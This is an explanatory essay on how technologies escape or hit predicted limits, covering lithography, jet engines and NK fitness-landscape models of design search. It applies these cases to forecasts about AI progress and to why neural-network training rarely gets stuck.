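Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower the voltage by 30%. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and voltage squared to 0.49, while the transistor can switch about 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.49 times as much power and space. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, all running 43% faster, without getting any hotter.

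This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors had begun to leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers largely stopped raising the speed of individual processors and put several on each chip instead.

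Manufacturers still packed transistors more tightly, but it took bigger changes. From about 2011 they stood the transistor's channel on edge, like a fin, so that the gate controlling it could cover three sides instead of one, which reduced current leakage. In newer designs the gate surrounds the channel. In 2019 manufacturers also began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is about a fourteenth of the previous light source's.

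Customers saw a much smoother trend than engineers did. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation, adjusted for cloud computing and new types of chip, kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, about ten years after Dennard scaling ended, and then fell more slowly.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density on schedule requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, research effort therefore doubled roughly every 11 years. Chip density has grown steadily over time, but the average researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much to that growth. AI progress could likewise look steady only because its inputs keep growing, and they have been growing much faster than the number of chip researchers did.

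Steady progress also discouraged alternatives. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that companies had little reason to gamble on specialised chips while Moore's law made profits from general-purpose ones predictable. Machine-learning researchers came to treat hardware as something to work around. Neural networks took off only after researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games, suited them well. Some good ideas in AI may now lack suitable hardware, and the current boom in data centres for large neural networks could prolong the delay.

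### The predicted end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and project a pattern onto it through a template called a mask. They then strip away the exposed resist, use what remains to guide the next step, and repeat the process up to twenty times. From 1977 on, experts confidently predicted that this technique, optical lithography, would soon reach its limit. They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it, because both have much shorter wavelengths than light.

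Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why these predictions kept failing. The study was published in a journal in 1995. She used data on every project between 1962 and 1986 to develop an aligner, the machine that positions the mask and projects the pattern. She also interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry.

The predictions came from a standard formula for the smallest detail that an aligner can focus:

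*resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

Numerical aperture is a measure of lens size, and *k₁* depends on such things as the lens and the resist. In the late 1970s experts put *k₁* at about 1. They also thought that numerical aperture could not usefully exceed about 0.167, because a larger lens reduces the depth of focus. That is the distance by which the wafer's surface can be too high or too low before the image blurs:

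*depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture²*

Here *k₂* is 0.5. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, which requires 0.5 ÷ aperture² to be at least 3 ÷ aperture. The aperture therefore can't exceed 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. Wavelength cancels out, so a different light source would not have allowed a larger aperture. Shorter wavelengths seemed to be the only way to improve resolution, and experts doubted that light much below 240 nanometres would be practical.

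All three assumptions about lenses, users and materials turned out to be too pessimistic, and the calculated limit fell each time one of them changed:

| Assumptions | *k₁* | Wavelength (microns) | Aperture | Smallest detail (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source and lenses of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.436 | 0.167 | 2.6 |
| Shortest wavelength then thought practical | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.4 |
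| Larger lenses, with depth of focus only equal to resolution | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control, in research conditions | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which engineers could hardly enlarge beyond an aperture of 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses, which avoided this limit, went on sale in 1978. Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, then entered the industry. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus only about as large as the resolution. Better resists and tighter control of the process lowered *k₁* to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

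The formula was correct throughout, but the experts had mistaken the equipment and customers of their day for permanent features of the technology. Henderson thinks years of refining one design made these assumptions so familiar that people in the industry no longer noticed them. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, she points out, the same formula would have seemed to explain why the old technology had to be replaced.

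By the time she wrote, experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.20 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again. In a later trade article, Griff Resor described an industry plan to use optical lithography for about six more years and then print 0.10-micron details with another technology. That plan was soon outdated too. Longer-wavelength ultraviolet light remained the best option for advanced chips until extreme ultraviolet arrived in 2019, and manufacturers still use the longer wavelengths for many layers. Researchers originally called extreme ultraviolet lithography "soft X-ray" lithography, so the experts of 1977 arguably identified the right successor but expected it about forty years too soon.

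The rivals to optical lithography failed even though they were well funded. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But the first X-ray aligners aimed at details of 1 to 1.5 microns, and by 1994 a successful one would have had to reach about 0.1. X-ray masks were also more fragile than optical ones, and they had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. This example matters for the concern that investment in LLMs is taking money away from better designs, because it shows that a well-funded alternative can still lose if the established technology improves faster than expected.

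Electron beams show that a technology's lead can depend on what is measured. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, researchers had used them to make a 10-nanometre feature by about 1963. Commercial optical aligners of the late 1960s managed 10 to 15 microns, at least a thousand times coarser. Electron beams were far ahead of the optical trend in resolution, but a narrow beam draws slowly, as the trade site SemiWiki explains, and a chip factory needs both fine detail and speed. Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one.

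The history of lithography is a good reason to distrust confident claims that LLMs are about to hit a limit. Developers can improve the data, training and tools around a model, and users can learn to get more out of it, much as chipmakers learned to work with a shallower focus. But lithographers had a formula that showed which quantities mattered, and nobody has one for AI, so nobody can calculate where a ceiling might be. Lithography is also only one example, so we can infer little from it about how often other technologies escape their predicted limits.

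### Why propellers lose out near the speed of sound

A propeller's tips move faster than the aeroplane, because they spin while they travel forward. Suppose a propeller three metres across turns 1,500 times a minute, so that its tips circle at 236 metres per second. On an aeroplane flying at 469 mph, or 210 metres per second, the combined speed of the tips is

*√(236² + 210²) ≈ 316 metres per second*

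Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground, so the propeller tips are still slower than sound. If the aeroplane flew at 606 mph, they would reach 359 metres per second. Shock waves then form on the blades, and more of the engine's power goes into overcoming drag instead of producing thrust. A slower-turning propeller delays the problem, but the aeroplane's own speed still adds to the speed of the tips.

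The engine also limits speed. Drag rises with roughly the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with roughly the cube. Going from 469 to 606 mph takes about 2.2 times as much power, even before shock waves add more drag. Pilots can reduce drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but a piston engine then gets less oxygen. The air is also colder there, which slows sound, so the propeller reaches its limit at a lower speed. The British pilot and engineer Frank Whittle said in an interview quoted by WTOP's *America 250* (2026) that very fast aircraft would have to fly at up to 50,000 feet, too high for either pistons or propellers.

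Edward Constant, a historian of technology, called this kind of problem a "presumptive anomaly" in his 1980 book on the turbojet. The existing technology still works, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different system would do much better. Whittle made such an argument in a paper he wrote as a cadet in the late 1920s, when the speed record was about 320 mph. He wrote that aircraft could reach 500 mph only in the stratosphere and would need a rocket or a gas turbine to do it.

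This prediction held up well. Fritz Wendel's piston-engined record of 469 mph stood for thirty years. In 2017 a heavily modified wartime fighter reached 531 mph, a gain of 62 mph in 78 years. Engineers would probably have raised the record somewhat further if jets hadn't removed most of the reason to try. But no improvement in pistons or propellers could have changed the speed of sound, whereas the limits of lithography depended largely on things engineers could change.

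Arguments that LLMs will fail at long, unfamiliar tasks resemble presumptive anomalies, since they concern future conditions more than present failures. They are weaker because they don't rest on anything as firm as the speed of sound. Such an argument deserves more weight if it identifies a limitation that more data, training and tools could not remove.

### Whittle, von Ohain and the experts

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, and fuel burns in the compressed air. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back. People had tried to build gas turbines long before Whittle. An Englishman patented one in 1791, and in 1903 the Norwegian Aegidius Elling built the first that could keep itself running.

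Whittle took his idea for a jet engine to the British Air Ministry, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) recounts. The ministry, guided by its engineer Alan Griffith, believed that no available material could withstand the heat and stress, and that the engine would burn too much fuel. Whittle patented it anyway in 1930, but had no company to build it until 1936. In March 1937 Griffith wrote an official report that essentially called the jet engine uncompetitive. On 12 April Whittle's engine ran for the first time, and sped out of control to 8,000 revolutions a minute before he could shut it down.

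Hans von Ohain, a German physicist who knew nothing of Whittle's work, progressed faster with better support. He began thinking about jet propulsion in 1933 and received a patent in 1935. In April 1936 he joined the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who gave him a workshop, engineers and money. Von Ohain ran his first test engine on hydrogen to avoid the combustion problems that were delaying Whittle. It worked in March 1937, and on 27 August 1939 a Heinkel aircraft with one of his later engines made the first turbojet flight. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

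Griffith had developed an important theory of turbine design himself, although the magazine also says that he favoured piston engines and had a personal stake in the subject. He was partly right about the technology of 1930. Meher-Homji, in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, writes that Whittle needed compressors that could raise air to four times its original pressure, when existing ones reached two and a half times. Whittle also had to raise compressor efficiency from 65% to 80% and burn fuel ten times as intensely as the best boilers did.

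Small gains in efficiency mattered so much because only the power left over after driving the compressor is useful. Suppose a perfect turbine would produce 100 units of power and a perfect compressor would use 50. With a turbine that is 80% efficient and a compressor that is 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 80 units and the compressor uses 77, which leaves 3. If the compressor's efficiency rises to 80%, it uses 62.5 and leaves 17.5, nearly six times as much. Steady progress on one component could therefore make an impractical engine promising.

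Griffith judged a new technology as if the materials and components of the day were fixed, and the lithographers later made much the same mistake about an old one. The US Army Air Corps objected more to the schedule than to the idea when it turned down a jet fighter from Lockheed because it was unlikely to be ready before the end of the war.

Established engine companies did not start the work on jet engines in Britain or Germany. According to Meher-Homji, they spent the two decades to 1945 raising the power of piston engines from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500 through a long series of refinements. Price found in *Developments of Aero-Engine in War 1915 to 1950* that once a company had committed to one line of engine design, switching was difficult and costly because its knowledge came from its own earlier engines.

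Some insiders already had important parts of the jet engine but used them to improve piston engines. Sanford Moss of General Electric built turbines that ran on exhaust gas and pumped extra air into the cylinders. He later joked that he hadn't known how close he was to inventing the jet. In 1938 engineers at Langley, an American government laboratory, designed a compressor of a type that many later jets used. They too meant it for piston engines, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the laboratory's work on jets.

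Outsiders started the switch to jet engines but did not control it for long. The British government passed Whittle's work to Rolls-Royce and other companies, shared it with the United States, and eventually nationalised his firm. Companies that refused to switch did badly. Curtiss-Wright, once the leading maker of aircraft engines, resisted jets until the 1950s and became a subcontractor.

AI laboratories could likewise take over an outsider's design once it worked. Whittle built a working engine for less than $60,000, so a major technical advance can begin on a small budget. But his prototype was dangerous mainly to people nearby, and Britain needed aircraft companies and years of further work to turn it into a weapon. By contrast, a small group with a powerful new AI design might be able to copy it and rent computers to run it, without waiting for a larger company to take an interest.

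### What jets did to the speed record

The official speed record shows little sign of the switch to jets. According to FAI's *Fritz Wendel (GER)*, an entry in the international air sports federation's records, Wendel flew his piston-engined Messerschmitt at 755.14 km/h (469 mph) on 26 April 1939. The next official record came after the war, when a Gloster Meteor jet reached 975.68 km/h (606 mph) on 7 November 1945, according to FAI's *H.J. Wilson (GBR)*.

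The record therefore rose by 137 mph in about six and a half years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the earlier trend at 16 mph a year, so the size of the jump is

*137 ÷ 16 − 6.5 ≈ 2 years*

Including secret wartime flights makes little difference to whether aircraft speed shows a discontinuity. A German rocket plane reached 624 mph in October 1941, about seven years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts does not count a lead that small as a discontinuity.

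AI Impacts found only one jump in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976 that put it more than ten years ahead of the trend. On 10 March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph, which beat the record from the previous August by 310 mph and was 19 years ahead of the trend. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes an aircraft with triangular wings and an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. The jump came from refining the jet aircraft, more than 16 years after the first jet flight.

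AI Impacts also found that the record rose by 129 mph a year from 1955 to 1965, eight times as fast as before. That figure includes the 1956 jump. Splitting the official records into shorter periods gives a clearer picture:

| Period | Official record (mph) | Average rise per year (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1945, from piston to jet | 469 to 606 | 21 |
| 1945–1955 | 606 to 822 | 22 |
| August 1955–March 1956 | 822 to 1,132 | 310 in under seven months |
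| 1956–1965 | 1,132 to 2,070 | 103 |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 11 |

Even without the jump, the speed record rose more than six times as fast after 1956 as it had under the old trend. But in the first decade of jets it had risen only slightly faster than that trend, and after 1965 it almost stopped rising. Nobody has set a faster official record since 1976. Jets mainly allowed speed to rise faster and reach a higher limit, but the faster rise took years to appear.

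Airlines also moved to jets gradually, and top speed mattered less to them than to air forces. Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004), in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, note that passengers in the late 1950s could fly in a piston-engined Douglas DC-7, a Lockheed Electra or a jet-powered Sud Caravelle. The Electra was a turboprop, in which a gas turbine turns a propeller. They use the three aircraft as an example of different technologies that perform similarly.

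A new AI design might show its effects sooner than the jet engine did, because it could use existing data centres, whereas jet engineers had to wait for better alloys, wings and factories. A change in slope would also matter far more for AI. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a sixfold increase in that pace would mean a doubling about every five weeks, and after a year AI could handle tasks about 1,200 times as long. By then it would be only five years ahead of its old trend, which AI Impacts would not count as a jump.

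## Fitness landscapes: when step-by-step search gets stuck

Two decades of refinement made piston engines ten times as powerful but did not turn them into jet engines. Mathematical models of search help to explain why. They treat invention as a walk across a map of possible designs, and show when small improvements lead to the best design and when they stop at a worse one.

### A map of possible designs

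The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 to describe evolution. Each point is one possible set of genes, its height shows how well an organism with those genes survives and reproduces, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. Natural selection carries a species uphill to the nearest peak. In a passage quoted in Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Wright pointed out that there may be innumerable higher peaks on the far side of valleys. He thought the main problem of evolution was how a species gets from lower peaks to higher ones.

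Economists and management researchers later applied fitness landscapes to technology, replacing genes with designs and survival with performance. A local optimum is a design that no single small change can improve, even though better designs exist.

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues turned Wright's picture into a model whose ruggedness they could adjust. In Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, the simplest version has N parts, each of which can take one of two forms, written 0 or 1. Each part makes a contribution *w* to performance, which depends on its own form and on the forms of K other parts. Overall performance *W* is the average contribution:

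*W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N*

Kauffman and Weinberger draw each contribution at random from between 0 and 1 because they assume that real interactions are too complex to model in detail. Each part has a table of 2^(K+1) contributions, one for each combination of its own form and the forms of the K parts it depends on, so a part that depends on ten others has 2,048 possible contributions.

The value of K controls how rugged the landscape is. Changing one part replaces its own contribution and, on average, those of K parts that depend on it. The other contributions stay the same, so the correlation between the performance of neighbouring designs is

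*1 − (K + 1) ÷ N*

With 100 parts, this correlation is 0.99 if no part depends on any other, 0.89 if each depends on ten, and zero if each depends on all the rest. For designs that differ in *d* parts, Lobo and colleagues give the more general formula

*ρ(d) = (1 − d/N) × (1 − K/(N − 1))^d*

In the middle case, where K is 10, the fitness values of two designs that differ in ten parts have a correlation of only 0.31. A design's fitness is therefore a good guide to the fitness of its immediate neighbours, but a much weaker guide to that of designs ten changes away.

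When K is zero, a searcher can improve each part separately, and every uphill path leads to the same peak. When K is N − 1, a neighbouring design is no more likely to be good than one picked at random. Most interesting cases are in between.

### A climber that stops too soon

Three parts are enough to show how a search gets stuck. Suppose the eight possible designs perform as follows:

| Design | Performance | Neighbours that perform better |
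|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 001 |
| 001 | 0.60 | None |
| 010 | 0.30 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 011 | 0.50 | 001, 111 |
| 101 | 0.45 | 001, 111 |
| 110 | 0.70 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.90 | None |

A climber that starts at 000 and accepts only improvements has one possible move, to 001. It stops there because changing any single part makes performance worse. The best design, 111, is two changes away, but changing the first part alone lowers performance from 0.60 to 0.45, and changing the second alone lowers it to 0.50. Changing both at once raises it to 0.90.

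In this model, a design break is a single move that crosses a valley. The valley exists because the two new parts work well only together, like the compressor and turbine of a jet engine.

This climber would have done better starting from 010, even though 010 performs much worse than 000. From 000 it always ends at 001, but from 010 it has an even chance of reaching 111 if it picks at random among the available improvements.

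*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied this idea to companies. If the landscape has several peaks, an organisation's founding form has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organisation later finds. In Levinthal's model, organisations whose parts depend heavily on one another often fail when their environment changes, and those that survive tend to have made a successful "reorientation". Loosely connected organisations can adapt in small steps. Curtiss-Wright's decline after years of resisting jet engines fits this pattern, though a single company is weak evidence for it.

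Wright's own solution was a large population divided into many partly isolated groups, which he thought gave evolution the best opportunity to progress (Crow, 1994, *Sewall Wright*). Different combinations of genes could arise in each group, and successful ones could then spread to the others. This theory has been influential among biologists but remains controversial.

In the example, a climber that starts from a random design and chooses randomly among improvements has a 50% chance of reaching 111. If five climbers start independently, the chance that at least one gets there is about 97%. But this landscape has only two peaks, and larger ones can have so many that a few extra climbers make little difference.

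### How many peaks there are

The number of peaks is easiest to calculate on a fully random landscape, where K is N − 1. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, start from the fact that a design with N parts has N neighbours. Because performance is random, the design and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the best of the group. A given design is therefore a peak with probability 1 ÷ (N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is

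*2^N ÷ (N + 1)*

This gives 2 peaks for 3 parts, about 93 for 10, and about 49,900 for 20. One peak is the best design overall, and the others are only local optima.

Searchers can escape some of these traps by trying pairs of changes as well as single ones. With 20 parts, each design then has 210 neighbours instead of 20, so each step takes about ten times as much testing. The expected number of peaks falls by a factor of ten, to about 5,000.

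Climbs on a random landscape are short. On average, each improvement takes the climber halfway from its current rank to the top, which halves the number of neighbours that are better still. With 100 neighbours, the average climb lasts at most about seven steps. A climber that always chooses the best available improvement gets stuck even sooner, after fewer than two steps on average.

Less rugged landscapes are much kinder to small steps. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated climbs on landscapes with 96 parts, using 100 different landscapes for each value of K:

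| K | Correlation between neighbours | Average number of steps | Average performance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 28 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 19 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 0.49 | 9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 0.58 |

Climbers did better with a few interactions than with none, because interactions create more combinations, some of them very good. When K is 2, the highest peaks also tend to be close together, and climbers can reach them from more starting points than they can reach lower peaks. So a search that ends at a local optimum can still find a good design.

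Performance falls when nearly every part affects every other. If K rises along with N, the peaks that climbers reach fall towards the average of all designs, which is 0.5. On fully random landscapes, Kauffman and Weinberger found that final performance dropped from 0.66 with eight parts to 0.58 with 96. They call this a "complexity catastrophe".

This happens because each design's performance is an average of 96 random numbers, which varies little between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of a design and its 96 neighbours is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives it a performance of 0.57. But when K stayed at 2, final performance was about 0.70 regardless of the number of parts. Adding parts therefore does little harm in this model unless it also adds many interactions.

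Biologists have measured a few real fitness landscapes. *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2014) reports growing evidence that these are considerably rugged but smoother than a fully random model predicts. The measurements cover very small areas, though. Kaznatcheev cites a survey of 12 experiments, half of which mapped only four or five positions in an organism's genes. Because the measurements concern genes, they are also weak evidence about machines.

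### Why random leaps slow down

A stuck searcher can change many parts of a design at once. On a rugged landscape, a big enough change is like picking a new design at random. A searcher making changes this big can reach any design, so no peak can trap it, but improvements soon become rare.

Suppose the current design is better than half of all designs. A random leap then has a one-in-two chance of finding something better, so the expected wait is two tries. The new design will, on average, be halfway between the old one's rank and the top, which means it beats three-quarters of all designs. The next improvement takes about four tries, the one after that takes eight, and the expected wait keeps roughly doubling. Kauffman and Levin therefore estimate the number of improvements *S* after *G* tries as

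*S = log₂ G*

That is about ten improvements in the first thousand tries, and only ten more in the next 999,000.

Even this is slightly optimistic, because it ignores how much luck varies. The thousandth random design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best so far, and the millionth has a one-in-a-million chance. Adding up these chances for every design after the first gives about six improvements in a thousand tries and 13 in a million tries.

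Kauffman and Levin tested different sizes of change on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Single changes to the route brought rapid improvement at first, but progress had nearly stopped after about 60 steps. Making two or three changes at a time kept producing improvements for longer. Four at a time was slower than three, and rearranging the whole route was slower still. They argue that a searcher who has found a good hill loses that information by leaping somewhere else.

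Trying radical ideas at random is therefore an unreliable way to escape a local optimum. If the current design is already very good, nearly all radical alternatives will be worse. A modest change to several parts at once has a better chance of improving it.

### Searching far, then near

*Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 1998; final version 2000) found that companies should search far from their current technology when it is poor or average, and close to it when it is good.

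Their approximation measures performance in standard deviations above the average of all designs. If *ρ* is the correlation between neighbours and the current design has performance *θ*, then designs *d* changes away have

*average performance = ρ^d × θ*

*standard deviation = √(1 − ρ^(2d))*

Performance therefore falls back towards the average as distance increases, while the range of possible results widens. About one design in six will be at least one standard deviation above the average for its distance, so that is roughly what a company can expect from the best of six tries. If *ρ* is 0.9, the results are:

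| Current performance | Best of six tries, one change away | Best of six tries, ten changes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 2 (very good) | 2.24 | 1.63 |

A company with an average design gains about twice as much by looking ten changes away as by looking nearby, while a company with a very good design can expect a small gain nearby and a loss further away.

The same researchers describe simulations in a patent application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001). Each design had 100 parts, and they sampled 5,000 designs at every distance from 1 to 100 parts changed. Starting from average performance, the best plan was to change about 50 parts on the smoothest landscape and about five on a somewhat more rugged one. Once performance was high, the best place to search on both landscapes was right next to the current design.

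Kauffman and colleagues also assume that testing a design costs more the further it is from the current one. In their model, higher costs shorten the best search distance, and a company with a good enough design should stop searching.

They suggest that this explains why early bicycles came in such varied shapes, some with a huge front wheel and others with a huge back one, before designers turned to adjusting details. Aircraft followed a similar course. By one estimate, people flew thousands of designs in the 1920s and 1930s, and only a few hundred survived to form the basis of modern aviation. The pattern closely resembles the technology cycle, but the model produces it without customers or industry standards, because distant searches stop finding better designs.

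A company can therefore use the best search strategy available to it and still never find the highest peak. This supports DeepMind's expectation that laboratories will neglect alternatives while their current methods work.

The rule describes what a company should do, but companies may act differently. Lobo and colleagues cite many studies in which companies mostly searched close to what they already knew. A company with a mediocre design may therefore stay near it for too long.

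### Neutral paths

All these climbers take a step only if it is an improvement. Lobo and colleagues argue that real companies often accept changes that make no noticeable difference, and that a series of such changes can lead around a valley.

In the three-part example, suppose engineers can only sort designs by performance into four equal bands: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. A score on a boundary goes into the higher band. The designs 001 and 011 score 0.60 and 0.50, so both fall in the third band and look equally good. A climber that accepts equal performance can drift from 001 to 011 and then reach 111, in the top band, with a single change.

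Drifting is slow because the climber can also move back to 000 or return from 011 to 001. If it tests one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, it needs an average of 15 tests to get from 001 to 111. A climber that changed two parts at a time would need an average of three.

The width of the bands also matters. With ten bands, 001 ranks above 011, so the climber stays stuck. With two, 0.50 and 0.90 fall in the same band, so the climber wanders away from 111 soon after finding it.

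This path also shows how gradual changes in design can lead to a jump in performance. From 001 to 011, performance drops slightly to 0.50, and then changing one more part raises it to 0.90. The earlier change looked useless but made the last one valuable. Someone who watched only performance would have seen no progress before the jump, even though the design changed in two small steps.

Lobo and colleagues give an example from software. Programmers often rewrite code to make it clearer without changing what the program does. The new version is easier to extend, which makes later improvements possible. Deliberate rewriting is less like blind drift, but even then programmers may not know which future improvement it will help.

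Lobo and colleagues tested the general idea in simulations with 100 parts, each of which could take three forms. They ran a thousand searches for each combination of four degrees of ruggedness and four degrees of neutrality, with between 10 and 25 performance bands. On the three smoother kinds of landscape, neutrality slowed the search and tended to leave it at lower performance. On the most rugged kind, where the correlation was 0.2, neutrality led to better designs than ordinary climbing. An intermediate number of bands gave the best balance between speed and final performance.

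These results support neutral paths less strongly than the three-part example might suggest. With 100 parts, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours means that each part depends on about 79 others. Neutrality did not help at a correlation of 0.3, where each part still depends on about 69 others. Lobo and colleagues suspect that their method understates the benefit, because the neutral designs may not form long paths on such rugged landscapes. Other models build in connected paths more directly.

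Long neutral paths are also slow to cross because drift has no direction. Even on a single narrow ridge, the searcher goes backwards as often as forwards, so a path ten times as long takes roughly a hundred times as long to cross. Broad flat areas are worse. With 100 parts and a target three changes away, 97 of the 100 possible changes lead further from the target, and the chance of making the right three changes in a row is six in a million. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* proves that on some flat landscapes the expected search time grows exponentially with the number of positions, even when the search starts only a few steps from its target.

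Level paths do not extend all the way to the top, either. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied very large landscapes on which K is a fixed share of N. They proved that these landscapes contain exponentially many nearly best designs that are no more alike than random designs. If each part depends on a small enough share of the others, there is very probably a path of small steps that stays at a given level of performance. But as that level approaches the maximum, such paths become impossible, however small the share is. Neutral drift could therefore connect many fairly good designs without connecting the very best ones.

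Switching between two of those distant but nearly equal designs would change the design abruptly but hardly change performance, as when transatlantic cables switched from copper to optical fibre.

### Climbs that take practically forever

Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes where each part depends on only two others, every uphill path from certain starting points to a peak is exponentially long. This contradicts what researchers have often assumed, which is that step-by-step search will reach some peak fairly quickly, even if it is not the highest.

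A cleverer search method probably wouldn't solve the problem in general. If a standard assumption in computer science is correct, every evolutionary process will fail to find even a local peak in a reasonable time on some of these landscapes, even if it can cross valleys, drift along neutral paths or combine parts of different designs.

A landscape with only one peak can also take an extremely long time to climb. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes another of Kaznatcheev's constructions. It starts with a landscape that takes *k* steps to climb and adds two parts, in such a way that the climb then takes 2(*k* + 1) steps. The climber always chooses the best available improvement. If two parts take two steps, the climb grows as follows:

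| Number of parts | Steps to the peak |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 2,046 |
| 100 | About 2.3 quadrillion |

At one step a second, the last climb would take about 71 million years. The peak is at most 100 changes away, because there are only 100 parts, but the climber takes a far longer route by always choosing the largest immediate gain.

Small improvements therefore need not run out in any period that matters to people, which weakens the argument that refinement must eventually get stuck. But it also means that people can't rely on refinement to reach a particular level of performance, because a search can keep improving for a very long time and still be far from the top.

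Kaznatcheev's results concern the worst cases, on landscapes he designed to be hard. On the random landscapes that Kauffman and Weinberger simulated, climbers stopped within about 50 steps. Nobody knows which kind more closely resembles real technology. Even if improvements never run out, they may become too small to notice, since gains in evolution experiments tend to shrink as organisms adapt.

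### What the models leave out

**A changing landscape.** In these models, a design's performance never changes. Kauffman and Levin acknowledge that real landscapes change with their surroundings, and that a design's value may depend on what others are using. A local optimum can therefore stop being one. If better materials raised the performance of 011 from 0.50 to 0.65 in the three-part example, a step-by-step search at 001 could reach 111 through improvements alone. Something similar happened to neural networks when graphics chips became available, and to jet engines as compressors improved.

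**New parts.** The number of parts is also fixed, whereas engineers can add one temporarily, like scaffolding. Suppose a fourth part raises 001 from 0.60 to 0.65 and 011 from 0.50 to 0.75, but lowers 111 from 0.90 to 0.85. A climber at 001 could add the fourth part, change the second, change the first, and then remove the fourth. Performance would rise at every step, from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. Kaznatcheev describes the same kind of detour in genetics, where a third gene lets a species get around a fitness valley involving two others.

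Engineers can make a landscape less rugged by reducing K, which the models hold fixed during the search. Programmers, for instance, hide the inner workings of each part of a program behind a fixed interface so that they can change one part without disturbing the rest. How rugged a technology's landscape is therefore depends partly on how people have chosen to build it, and this may be as true of AI as of other software.

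**Theory.** The simulated searchers know nothing about a design until they test it, but Whittle used physics to work out that very fast aircraft would need a new kind of engine, without first testing hundreds of alternatives. Such knowledge can make a long leap practical. If a design has 100 parts that each have two forms, there are more than 75 million ways to change exactly five of them. If a theory shows that only ten of the parts matter, only 252 of those changes are worth considering. Random leaps become less promising as a design improves, but that need not be true of leaps guided by a good theory. A theory can also lead people to search in the wrong place, as it did when chipmakers bet on X-rays.

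## Whether the search for better AI designs gets stuck

Every AI model is the result of two searches. Training searches for good settings within one design, while researchers search for better designs. Training gets stuck much less often than people once feared, but that is weak evidence about whether researchers will get stuck too.

### Why training rarely gets stuck

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts them at random values, measures the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats many thousands of times. It works like hill climbing, except that the best settings are at the lowest point instead of the highest.

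Theory and experiments from the mid-2010s suggested that training is less likely to end in a poor local optimum than many researchers had expected until the early 2010s. Their expectation seems to have come from picturing landscapes with only two or three dimensions. At a local optimum, the loss has to rise in every direction. If a flat point had an even chance of curving upwards in each of 100 independent directions, the chance of its curving upwards in all of them would be less than one in 10³⁰. Nearly all flat points would then be saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Training can slow down at a saddle point, but it can still continue downwards. Real directions are not independent, and fewer of them lead down once the loss is already low, so local optima are mostly near the bottom, where getting stuck does little harm.

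In 2018 researchers trained image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. The final weights were very different, but they were connected by curved paths along which the loss stayed low, much like the neutral paths in fitness landscapes. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and nobody has proved that training finds the best possible weights. But laboratories now worry more about other failures. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions gradients that explode or vanish as models grow, and running out of memory.

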